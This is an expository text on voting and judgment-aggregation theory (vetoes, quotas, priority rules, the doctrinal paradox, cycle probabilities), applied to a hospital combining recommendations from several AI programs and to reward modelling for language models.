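Even this requirement can create a veto. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) restates a 1972 result by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein. If a rule avoids cycles in every profile and satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and May's positive responsiveness, then some adviser has a veto, meaning that whenever this adviser ranks X above Y, the collective result does not place Y above X.

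Positive responsiveness, which requires that one extra vote always break a tie, is the condition to question. Quota rules violate it, so they can avoid both cycles and individual vetoes, provided the panel is large enough relative to the number of options.

### How high the quota must be

Suppose n advisers rank m options, and a quota of k produces a cycle through all of them. The cycle has m steps, each with at least k supporters, so the steps have at least mk supporting votes in total. But no adviser can support all m steps, because that would require a circular ranking. Each adviser supports at most m − 1, which makes at most n(m − 1) votes. A cycle is therefore impossible if mk > n(m − 1), or

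k > n(m − 1)/m.

A cycle through fewer options would need an even lower quota, so a quota above n(m − 1)/m rules out every cycle. With nine advisers and four options, n(m − 1)/m is 6.75, so the quota must be at least seven.

Six votes are too few. Suppose the nine advisers rank the options as follows:

| Advisers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Three | A > B > C > D |
| Two | B > C > D > A |
| Two | C > D > A > B |
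| Two | D > A > B > C |

Of nine advisers, seven rank A above B, seven rank B above C, seven rank C above D, and six rank D above A. With a quota of six, all four rankings pass and form a cycle. With a quota of seven, the last one fails and A is the only unbeaten option, although two thirds of the advisers rank D above it. More generally, suppose n advisers split into m groups of nearly equal size, and each group ranks the same m options in the same circular order but starts at a different option. Any quota at or below n(m − 1)/m can then produce a cycle.

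The required share rises quickly, from more than two thirds for three options to more than nine tenths for ten. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, consider such thresholds impractically high for many votes on more than a few options. When there are at least as many options as advisers, only unanimity is sure to prevent a cycle. This already applies to the hospital, which has three programs and three treatments.

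Other neutral rules don't do much better. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about rules that avoid cycles, satisfy independence, treat the options equally, and never lower an option because it gained support. Under such a rule, if the panel is divided into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. If there are at least as many options as advisers, each adviser can be a group, so some individual has a veto. Blair and Pollak's *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982) does not require equal treatment of the options. It shows that if there are more options than advisers, any cycle-free rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives some adviser a veto over at least a certain number of pairs of options, which depends on how many advisers and options there are.

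A more general test uses the Nakamura number, named after Kenjiro Nakamura, the Japanese game theorist who published his theorem in 1979. A group is winning if its members can together place one option above another. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. A rule defined by its winning groups avoids cycles in every profile exactly when there are fewer options than this number. Under majority voting among three programs, the three pairs have no common member, so the number is three and only two options are safe. With a quota of seven out of nine, each smallest winning group leaves out two advisers. It takes five such groups to leave out all nine, so the number is five and four options are safe, which matches the formula.

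Nakamura's test also covers rules that treat advisers unequally. Suppose a group of programs wins only if it includes Program 1 and at least one other. Every winning group then includes Program 1, and this single veto is enough to prevent cycles on a list of any length. In the hospital's profile, surgery beats the drug and the drug beats waiting, but waiting cannot beat surgery without Program 1's support. Surgery, which is Program 1's first choice, is therefore the only unbeaten treatment.

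### Vetoes in proportion

In 1981, Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group of advisers a number of vetoes in proportion to its size, instead of letting each adviser block any option. A group with 30% of the advisers can block option X if all its members rank the same set of more than 70% of the options above X. In general, a group of t out of n advisers can block X if the share of the options that all its members rank above X is greater than 1 − t/n. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

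In Borda's example with 21 electors, 13 ranked both B and C above A. B and C are two thirds of the options, which is more than 1 − 13/21, so the 13 can block A, the plurality winner. In the hospital's cycle, no group can block any of the three treatments, so all three are in the core.

To choose from the core, Egor Ianovski and Aleksei Kondratev devised veto by consumption. Every option starts with one unit, and every adviser uses up its lowest-ranked remaining option at the same constant speed. When an option runs out, the advisers working on it move to their next-lowest. The last option left wins. Suppose the hospital adds treatment D to the circular profile:

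- Program 1: D > A > B > C
- Program 2: B > C > A > D
- Program 3: C > A > B > D

| Time | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | C | D | D | D |
| 0.5 to 1 | C | A | B | C |
| 1 to 1.25 | B | A | B | B |

A quarter of A remains, so surgery wins. With only the original three treatments, each program would have used up a different one, and all three would have run out at the same time. D loses to every other treatment by majority, but adding it breaks this tie because Programs 2 and 3 spend time removing D while Program 1 removes C. The supplier of Program 1 could exploit this by listing treatments that only its own program ranks highly.

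In Moulin's older method, voting by veto, each adviser in turn strikes out its lowest-ranked remaining option. It is simpler, but the winner can depend on the order of the advisers. If Program 1 goes first, then 2, then 3, they strike C, D and B, and surgery wins. If Program 3 goes first, then 1, then 2, they strike D, C and A, and the drug wins. Both winners are in the core. With n advisers and n + 1 options, each adviser strikes one option that it ranks below the winner. For any group of t advisers, that leaves at most n − t options that all of them could rank above the winner, which is too few for the group to block it.

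Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe plurality veto, which combines first and last places in two phases. Each adviser puts a token on its first choice. Then all but one of the advisers take turns removing a token from the option they rank lowest among those that still have tokens, and the last token marks the winner. In the original cycle, the adviser without a turn cannot remove the token from its lowest-ranked treatment, and that treatment wins.

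Nevertheless, if advisers and options are points in space and advisers rank nearer options higher, plurality veto guarantees that the winner's total distance from the advisers is at most three times the smallest possible total. No rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller multiple. This guarantee assumes accurate rankings. Alipour and Goyal instead model rankings as noisy signals of how much each option benefits each voter, and measure how many times larger the best option's total benefit can be than the winner's. This ratio stays below a fixed limit under Borda's and Copeland's rules, however many options there are. Under plurality veto it grows with the logarithm of the number of options, because the rule penalises last places so heavily. With fewer than about 400 options, though, their bounds don't prove that plurality veto is worse than Borda's rule. A choice among machine-written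 texts could involve more options than that, but a hospital's choice is unlikely to.

### Testing rules against the veto core

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, used the proportional veto core to judge how well voting rules find statements that a divided group can accept. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini wrote 100 statements and ranked them on behalf of 100 fictional people. The researchers repeated this ten times per topic. They applied each rule to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, but scored its winner against the full set.

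The score, called critical epsilon, measures how far a statement is from the core. Each group of voters has a total, which is its share of the electorate plus the share of statements that all its members rank above the winner. The winner's score is the amount by which the largest total exceeds 1, or zero if none does. If 40% of the voters all rank the same 70% of the statements above the winner, and no group has a larger total, the winner scores 0.10.

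| Rule | Abortion | Average of the six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |

Schulze's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise compares chains of majorities. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. In the researchers' tests on real preference data, Borda's rule again scored best among the standard rules and plurality scored worst.

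Veto by consumption came first, but this is weak evidence of its general merit, because the rule always picks from the core of the sample it is given, and critical epsilon measures distance from the core of the full set. The experiment does show that a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements is usually large enough. The ranking of the other rules is more informative, since nobody designed them for this measure. But options score well on critical epsilon when no sizeable group strongly opposes them. It does not measure average benefit or accuracy, so a correct diagnosis would score badly if many programs ranked it low.

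The study also tested language models that wrote a compromise themselves. A model given only the topic of abortion wrote statements that scored 0.0103 on average, where lower is better. With only conservative voters, the score rose to 0.2775, compared with 0.1751 for a random choice and 0.0013 for veto by consumption.

Chooi and colleagues object to the use of Schulze's rule in the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group to agree on and selects among them. Its designers chose the rule because identical copies of a statement cannot change the result. In Chooi and colleagues' example, 99 statements are neutral and interchangeable, and one insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under Schulze's rule. With proportional vetoes, any group of more than 1% of the voters can block it if all its members rank the other 99% of the statements higher.

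This protection depends on who writes the list. With 99 insulting statements and one neutral one, a group would need more than 99% of the voters to prevent an insulting statement from winning. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. A rule that ignores copies is safer where interested parties supply the options.

### Caution and its cost

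The main objection to vetoes is that they protect the default whether or not it is good, and give the most power to the adviser that objects most. Under a unanimity rule, no program can get a treatment approved on its own, but a program that objects to everything can block every treatment. Suppliers may have a reason to build such programs if hospitals blame them for harmful treatments but not for harmful delays.

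Requiring unanimity blocks more good treatments as programs are added. If each program independently rejects 10% of good treatments, a unanimity rule blocks 27% of them with three programs and 61% with nine. Requiring approval from only seven of the nine blocks about 5%. If one of the nine programs rejects every treatment, the seven-vote rule blocks 19% of good treatments, while the unanimity rule blocks all of them.

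A bias toward inaction can be justified because some errors do far more harm than inaction, which is why courts presume innocence. How strong the bias should be depends on how much harm each error does. In the earlier panel, three independent programs are each right 70% of the time, and surgery and waiting are assumed equally likely to be right beforehand. A two-to-one vote for surgery gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 that surgery is right, and a unanimous vote gives about 12.7 to 1. If a wrong operation does less than 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong decision to wait, the doctor should follow the majority. If it does between 2.3 and 12.7 times as much, the doctor should insist on unanimity. Above that, even a unanimous vote doesn't justify surgery. If two of the programs are copies of each other, a unanimous vote gives odds of only about 5.4 to 1.

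The reply therefore supports a veto only where wrongly keeping the default does less harm than wrongly departing from it. Waiting does little harm with a slow-growing cyst but great harm with a burst appendix, so a single quota would be wrong for at least one of the two patients.

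## Priority rules and recommendations that come with reasons

A hospital can also rank its programs by how much it trusts them and consult them in that order, using a later program only where the earlier ones do not decide. This is a priority rule, and it can be applied to criteria as well as advisers. Velázquez-Quesada (2017), in *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, compares it to the way a dictionary orders words, which is why logicians call it the lexicographic rule.

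Suppose the priority order is Program 1, Program 2, Program 3. If Program 1 ranks surgery > drug > waiting, that is the collective ranking, whatever the other two submit. With complete strict rankings, a priority rule therefore makes the first adviser a dictator. If Program 1 instead ties surgery with the drug and puts both above waiting, Program 2's ranking determines the order of surgery and the drug, and Program 3's ranking matters only if Program 2 ties them too. Program 1 is still a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the collective ranking never contradicts its strict preferences.

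The rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions and is better than copying Program 1 alone, which would leave surgery and the drug tied even if both other programs preferred surgery. But the way the rule passes on ties matters. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, point out that once ties are possible, Arrow's definition of a dictator covers many different rules, including some that violate transitivity and independence. For example, a weighted majority in which one voter is a dictator can still produce a cycle when that voter ties all the options. A priority rule avoids this by passing each tie to one program at a time.

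The order of trust can differ from person to person. In Velázquez-Quesada's model, each member of a group has their own view of who is reliable, so the same rankings can lead different members to different results. A children's ward could put the program with the best record on children first in its order of trust, while other wards put it last.

A program may also leave a pair unranked, which is different from a tie. Suppose Program 1 ranks A above C but has no data on B, and Program 2 ranks C > B > A. If the software treats Program 1's gaps as ties and uses Program 2 to break them, Program 1 puts A above C, while Program 2 puts C above B and B above A, so the combined ranking is a cycle.

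### Where priority is the only possibility

*Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, 2002) studies priority among rankings that may have gaps. Its rule places X at least as high as Y if every adviser either does the same or is overruled by a higher-priority adviser who ranks X strictly above Y. In the last example, the rule ranks A above C but leaves B unranked against both, so there is no cycle.

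They prove that this is the only way to combine preference relations that satisfies natural conditions similar to Arrow's. The result doesn't always imply a dictator, because "priority" includes more than a strict ranking of advisers. Two operations, called "but" and "on the other hand", can express any system of priorities. The first puts one adviser above another. The second puts them on the same level, so if they rank a pair in opposite directions, the pair is left unranked. If all the advisers are on one level, the rule is the version of unanimity that leaves disputed pairs unranked, and there is no dictator. *Arrovian juntas* describes hierarchies of this sort, with a group of voters at each level.

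*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007), a note that builds on their analysis, derives a similar result for two advisers from these conditions:

- Permutation invariance: the names of the options make no difference.
- Locality: a strong version of Arrow's independence condition.
- Abstentions: if one adviser ties a pair, the other decides.
- Closed agenda: the verdict on a pair is always the verdict of at least one of the advisers.
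- Overruling: if one adviser's opinion prevails over the other's in one kind of disagreement, it prevails in every kind.

The proof fills in a table. For any pair of options, each adviser can prefer the first, prefer the second, tie them or leave them unranked, which makes 16 combinations. The first two conditions ensure that each combination has a fixed verdict. The abstentions condition settles the seven combinations that include a tie, and the closed agenda condition settles the three others in which the advisers agree. In one of the remaining six, Program 1 prefers A to B and Program 2 prefers B to A. One of the two programs must prevail there, by the closed agenda condition, and the same program prevails in the other five, by the overruling condition, so the completed table is a priority rule.

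The closed agenda condition rules out any compromise, such as leaving a disputed pair unranked. The note replaces it with two weaker conditions: a unanimous verdict must stand, and the collective verdict must not change when an adviser moves closer to it. This allows exactly one more rule, which leaves a pair unranked whenever the advisers disagree about it and neither considers it a tie.

The proof relies mostly on overruling, and assuming overruling comes close to assuming the conclusion. The note acknowledges that overruling goes against the spirit of democracy. This is not a serious objection when the advisers are programs. Permutation invariance is harder to accept for a hospital, because it prevents the hospital from trusting Program 1 about operations and Program 2 about drugs.

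### Ignoring small differences

Programs that report numbers almost never produce a tie. If survival comes first, and one treatment offers an 81.3% chance and another 81.2%, a strict priority rule picks the first however much more it costs. The natural remedy is to ignore differences too small to matter. Suppose a hospital scores three treatments as follows:

| Treatment | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
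| A | 7 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 3 |

The hospital prefers the safer of two treatments if their safety scores differ by more than 1.5, and otherwise the cheaper one. The scores of A and B differ by 1, so it prefers A, which is cheaper. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But the scores of A and C differ by 2, so it prefers C, which is safer. These preferences form a cycle, even though there was no vote and no disagreement about the scores.

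The psychologist Amos Tversky analysed rules of this kind, which he called lexicographic semiorders, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). They can produce intransitive preferences because "about as safe as" is not transitive, just as a doctor's indifference between neighbouring doses is not. A priority rule without a threshold doesn't have this problem, because ties in a proper ranking are transitive.

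A hospital could follow part of the cycle without noticing. Suppose it uses C and considers one replacement a year. In the first year it switches to B, which is cheaper and only slightly less safe. In the second year it switches to A for the same reason. It now uses A, which ranks below C under its own rule, although both switches followed that rule.

The hospital could repair the rule in three ways, each with a drawback. It could sort safety scores into fixed bands, such as one for scores below 8 and one for scores of 8 or above. B and C then tie on safety, which gives B > C > A. Bands always produce a ranking, but they treat 7.9 and 8.1 as different and 8.1 and 9.9 as the same. The hospital could also discard every treatment more than 1.5 points below the safest and take the cheapest of the rest. That selects B, but it violates independence, since A would win if C were not on the list.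 Or the hospital could decide how much money a point of safety is worth and add up the scores, but then safety no longer comes first.

### When a majority rejects its own conclusion

Advisers often give reasons with their recommendations, and the reasons can be combined too. Suppose three programs each assess whether a patient has a condition and whether a drug is safe for that patient. The hospital should give the drug if and only if both answers are yes.

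| | Has the condition? | Is the drug safe? | Give the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Program 2 | yes | no | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each program is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Programs 1 and 2 form the majority on the condition, and Programs 1 and 3 form the majority on safety, so only Program 1 accepts both premises.

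Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell a case from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges split the same way as the programs, so the defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability and loses if it counts votes on each of the two issues.

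List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose at least two advisers judge the statements P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". The collective judgments should be complete (for each statement, they include it or its negation), consistent (they never include both) and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them). No rule can guarantee this for every profile of advisers who meet the same standards if it also satisfies two further conditions:

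- Anonymity: the same condition as in May's theorem.
- Systematicity: the collective verdict on a statement depends only on which advisers accept it, and in the same way for every statement.

The table above gives the proof for three programs. By anonymity and systematicity, the rule's decision on a statement can depend only on how many programs accept it. P (the patient has the condition), Q (the drug is safe) and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, deductive closure adds "P and Q", which contradicts the accepted negation. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a statement it has already rejected.

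The same argument works for any larger odd panel if the extra advisers come in pairs, one accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. With an even panel, some profile gives "P and Q" exactly as many supporters as its negation, so the rule must accept both or neither. Changing the quota doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof doesn't depend on the number of votes needed for acceptance.

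### How the theorem relates to Arrow's

The hospital's original cycle fits the same table. The two premises are "A is above B" and "B is above C", and the conclusion is "A is above C", which follows by transitivity. Program 1 (A > B > C) accepts all three statements. Program 2 (B > C > A) accepts only the second premise, and Program 3 (C > A > B) accepts only the first. The majority accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion.

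Chapman (2002), in *Rational Aggregation*, wrote that List and Pettit's translation of rankings into statements suggests that combining preferences is a special case of their theorem. Their 2002 theorem is too weak for that, because it assumes more than Arrow's does. It requires anonymity, which excludes all unequal weights, while Arrow excludes only dictators. It also requires systematicity, meaning that the rule treats every statement alike, which is stronger than Arrow's independence condition. Later theorems about judgments replace anonymity with a ban on dictators, alongside other conditions, and this work has produced a generalisation of Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

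As with single-peaked rankings, majority rule gives consistent results for some panels. List and Pettit report a result by List for an odd number of advisers who can be lined up so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments are then those of the adviser in the middle, so they are consistent. If Program 3 rejected both premises, the programs would line up in the order 1, 2, 3, and the majority would agree with Program 2 on everything. Such an ordering is plausible for programs that differ only in how cautious they are, but less so for programs with different strengths, such as one good at diagnosis and another good at detecting drug interactions.

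### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The hospital can take a majority vote on each premise and derive the conclusion, or it can take a single vote on whether to give the drug. If a majority votes to give the drug, those same programs accept both premises, so voting on the premises leads to the same decision. But voting on the premises can also favor the drug when a majority would vote against giving it, so the single vote is the more cautious procedure.

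Suppose each of three programs is right about each premise 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. The table shows how often each procedure then leads to the right decision.

| Patient | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition, drug is safe | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise is true | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither premise is true | 95.3% | 97.7% |

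If each premise is true of half the patients, independently of the other, then with three programs premise voting is right 80.7% of the time and conclusion voting 80.9%, so the choice mainly affects which mistakes the hospital makes. With nine programs the figures are 90.6% and 85.7%. When both premises are true, a program gets both right only 49% of the time, so it recommends the drug to slightly fewer than half of the patients who should have it. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger panel voting on the conclusion then withholds the drug from such patients more often.

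Premise voting also gives the doctor reasons that support the decision, and it lets the hospital leave each question to the programs that are good at it instead of needing every program to judge both. But it assumes that the reasons a program reports are the ones behind its recommendation, which is far from certain with language models.

However, premise voting can overturn a unanimous recommendation. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise wins by two votes to one, so premise voting approves the sacrifice.

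Premise voting also rewards misreporting if an adviser cares only about the final decision. In the drug example, Program 2 concludes that the patient has the condition but recommends against the drug. If it falsely reported that the patient didn't have the condition, that premise would lose two votes to one and the hospital would withhold the drug. When the programs vote only on the conclusion, a program can't make its preferred decision more likely by voting against it.

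List and Pettit note that nothing independently marks some statements as premises and others as conclusions, so people may also disagree about which statements to use as premises. A hospital might split "is the drug safe?" into questions about kidney function and interactions with other drugs. A majority of programs could then answer each question favourably even though most rated the drug unsafe.

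Voting on the conclusion avoids these problems, but it gives the doctor no coherent explanation. In the example, one opponent of the drug thinks it is unsafe and the other thinks the patient doesn't have the condition, so the doctor can't tell from the vote whether to order another diagnostic test or look for a different drug.

Much of the paradox disappears if the programs' answers are evidence about facts. On the same assumptions, a vote of two to one makes each premise 70% likely to be true, so both are true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. One can consistently think that the patient probably has the condition, that the drug is probably safe, and that at least one of these claims is probably false. Whether to give the drug then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the workers' judgments were equally reliable, all three premises would be true with probability of about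 0.34, so their unanimous rejection would probably be right. List and Pettit's theorem covers yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence.

### Settling the questions in a fixed order

A group can answer a set of yes-or-no questions one at a time, voting on a question only if the earlier answers don't already determine its answer. The results are always consistent, but in the drug example they depend on the order of the questions.

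| Question settled last | Has the condition? | Is the drug safe? | Give the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the drug safe? | yes | no | no |
| Has the condition? | no | yes | no |

The last question gets the answer that most programs reject. Whoever sets the order therefore has the same kind of power as someone who orders pairwise comparisons. The order also determines what goes into the patient's record. In the second row, the hospital records the drug as unsafe because of a vote about whether to give it, although two of the three programs consider it safe. A doctor who later relied on that entry would be misled. Questions of fact should therefore come before the decision that depends on them, which makes the procedure the same as premise voting.

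Sometimes events set the order in which a group decides questions. In List and Pettit's example, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, so by September its earlier votes bear on whether to cut other spending. A party can accept this more easily than a hospital, because its earlier decisions were commitments, and keeping commitments has some value in itself. It can also revise one of them. For a hospital, later evidence should be able to overturn an earlier finding, so giving a question priority only because it came up first is hard to defend.

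Higher quotas prevent inconsistency here, much as they prevent cycles. List and Pettit report that with k statements and their negations, a quota of more than (k − 1)/k of the advisers guarantees consistency. The example has three statements, about the condition, the drug's safety and the recommendation, so the quota is more than two thirds, which means all three programs must agree. No answer has that much support, so the doctor would get no verdict on any of the three questions. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on such broad agreement would usually be in "a state of suspended animation".

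They also describe an arrangement that might suit a hospital better, in which one person may settle the matter only when the majority's judgments conflict with one another, and others can appeal the decision. A doctor in that role could see that the programs disagree about both the diagnosis and the drug's safety, and order whichever test would resolve more of the doubt.

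## How likely cycles are in probability models

To calculate how often majority voting will produce a cycle, one has to assume how likely each profile is. The oldest assumption, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, is that each adviser independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Most of its users admit it is unrealistic, but it gives definite numbers to compare with the results of other assumptions.

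### Three programs and three treatments

Without ties there are six rankings of three treatments, so three programs have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. To count the cyclic ones, we can start with the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Each of these three verdicts needs at least two supporters, so together they need at least six votes. As in the argument about quotas, no program can support all three verdicts, so every program must support exactly two and reject a different one. The only such rankings are the hospital's original three: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

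There are six ways to assign these rankings to the programs, and the reverse cycle adds six more profiles, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

Two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise verdicts are cycles, but the probability of a cycle is below 25% because the verdicts are related, as Harrison-Trainor (2020) explains in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*. In four of the six rankings, A is either above both B and C or below both, so if A beats B, it is more likely to beat C as well.

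Larger panels produce cycles slightly more often: 6.9% of the time with five advisers, 7.5% with seven and 7.8% with nine. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated the limit for very many advisers in 1952. It equals

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

The 1/4 is the probability that A would beat both B and C if the two majority results were independent. The 1/3 inside the arcsine is the correlation between A's margin over B and its margin over C. A is above both or below both in two thirds of the rankings and between them in one third, so the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

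Panels with an even number of advisers often have no Condorcet winner simply because their votes tie. Two programs that rank three treatments at random produce a Condorcet winner only if they have the same first choice, which happens a third of the time. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) shows that the chance of a winner is close to its limit for odd panels but significantly lower for even ones, although both approach the same value as the panel grows.

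### Longer lists of options

A cycle somewhere on the list is much more common than the absence of a Condorcet winner. The table gives Harrison-Trainor's figures for impartial culture.

| Options | No Condorcet winner, three advisers | No Condorcet winner, very many advisers | Some cycle, very many advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 47% |

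With four options and a very large panel, 8.5% of profiles have a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the other three options. Another 8.5% have a cycle among three options that all beat the fourth, and 9% have a cycle through all four. A doctor lacks a clear first choice only in the last two cases.

Cycles become more common as options are added because the number of groups of three grows quickly. Ten options contain 120 such groups. When three programs vote under impartial culture, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, so a profile contains about 6.7 cyclic groups on average.

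Condorcet winners disappear more slowly. In 1968, Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured that for a fixed panel the chance of one falls to zero as the list grows. Robert May (not the Kenneth May of the theorem on two options) proved this in 1971 and found the exact rate for three voters. The rate for larger panels remained unknown until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, showed that with 2*k* − 1 voters and *n* options the probability is approximately

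*C*ₖ · *n*^(−(*k* − 1)/*k*),

where *C*ₖ depends only on the size of the panel. For three advisers this is about 2.78/√*n*, or 28% for 100 options and 2.8% for 10,000. (The formula is for long lists. With three options it gives a probability above 1.)

A rough argument explains the square root. Suppose all three programs put option X a fraction *x* of the way down their lists. A random rival is above X in at least two lists with probability about 3*x*². With *n* rivals, X is likely to beat them all only if *nx*² is small, so *x* can't be much more than 1/√*n*. The chance that all three programs rank X that high is about (1/√*n*)³. Any of the *n* options could be the winner, so the chance that some option beats all the others is about *n* × *n*^(−3/2) = 1/√*n*.

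For larger panels of fixed size, the exponent moves from −1/2 towards −1, so the chance of a Condorcet winner falls faster as options are added. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences*, proves that the chance also falls to zero when the numbers of advisers and options grow together, provided the number of advisers grows faster than the fourth power of the number of options.

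### When a reward model can fit the majority

Language models can write any number of responses to one prompt, so long lists are normal. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the probability of cycles to study what reward models can represent. Their standard is lenient because only the order of the rewards matters. A reward model captures the annotators' preferences if it gives the preferred response a higher reward whenever a majority prefers one response to another.

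They prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, such rewards exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules them out because, for example, A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's and C's exceed A's. To prove the converse, they can arrange the responses in a line so that each beats the next, by adding them one at a time and placing each new one just before the first response it beats, or at the end if it beats none. If a later response beat an earlier one, those two and any responses between them would form a cycle. Without cycles, each response therefore beats all those after it, so rewards that decrease along the line match every majority preference.

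The theorem concerns whether suitable rewards exist. The usual training method may still miss them, because it tends to follow the Borda count.

Next, Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators the probability of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. For three annotators under impartial culture, divide the responses into separate groups of three. The groups behave independently and each is cyclic with probability 1/18, so *n* responses contain no cyclic group with probability (17/18)^(*n*/3). The chance of a cycle is then at least 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true chances are higher, because this argument ignores cycles that cross between groups. (With four annotators, a strict cycle needs at least four responses, but groups of four work in the same way.)

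### Responses of unequal quality

Under impartial culture, an annotator is as likely to prefer a useless response to a brilliant one as the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the near-certainty of cycles and Sauermann's rate to the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on until all are ranked. Impartial culture is the special case in which all weights are equal.

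Sauermann's exponent still holds, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits while the list grows, even if one response is a clear favourite. Suppose one response has weight 10 and all the others have weight 1. Each annotator ranks the favourite above any given rival with probability 10/11, so two or more of three annotators prefer that rival only 2.3% of the time. With nine rivals, the favourite beats them all at least 79% of the time. With 10,000 rivals, its chance of beating them all is below 1%, because there is almost always some rival that two or more annotators prefer.

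The result describes a trend on very long lists and is of little use for short ones. Even with equal weights and a million responses, the proved upper limit on the probability of a Condorcet winner for three annotators is far above 1, so it rules nothing out. The paper's simulations, however, do follow the predicted rate.

The model also makes strong assumptions about the annotators. Each must have a complete, strict ranking of every response, drawn independently of the others' rankings and using the same weights. Liu and colleagues relax this a little by allowing a minority to have arbitrary rankings. With five annotators, one can have an arbitrary ranking and the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero, but with three the theorem allows no exceptions. They acknowledge that in practice annotators usually rank only a few responses.

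### Training by a two-player game

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, uses no rewards. Two language models each produce a response, and each is trained to maximise the probability that annotators prefer its own. A policy is a set of probabilities for giving each response. Halpern and colleagues explain that the goal of training is to find the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent.

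Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the best policy always gives the same response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner:

1. If a response beats every other, always giving it wins more than half the comparisons against any different response and exactly half against itself. No other policy has such a good worst case.
2. If there is no Condorcet winner, some rival beats any response the model might always give. An opponent that always gave this rival would win more than half the time. A suitable mixture can guarantee at least half, so the best policy must mix.

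In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier weighted example, A beat B by a margin of 0.30, B beat C by 0.50 and C beat A by 0.20, so the model should give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against this mixture, every option wins half its comparisons.

A cycle alone does not make the best policy a mixture of responses. In one example, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them by 53%, 52% and 51%, so the best policy always gives the fourth. Even without a Condorcet winner, the mixture can leave out some responses in the top cycle.

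Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a model trained to maximise a reward without restraint tends to settle on one response. But the game's solution mixes responses because majorities conflict, which doesn't help a minority that loses consistently. If 51% of annotators prefer one response to every alternative, the other 49% never get the response they prefer. The comparison with reward maximisation also assumes that training runs to the optimum with almost no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers usually stop earlier and keep such a penalty, so the model collapses only partially to one response.

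### How close equal likelihood is to the worst case

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that, for three options and a very large panel, no distribution of rankings makes cycles more likely than the impartial culture does, unless the population the advisers come from already has a cyclic majority. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, shows that if some rankings are even slightly more likely than others, the probability of a cycle usually falls from 8.8% to zero as the panel grows, but rises to one if the imbalance reproduces Condorcet's pattern. List thinks a fall to zero is more plausible, because its conditions are less demanding and there is little evidence of cycles in practice.

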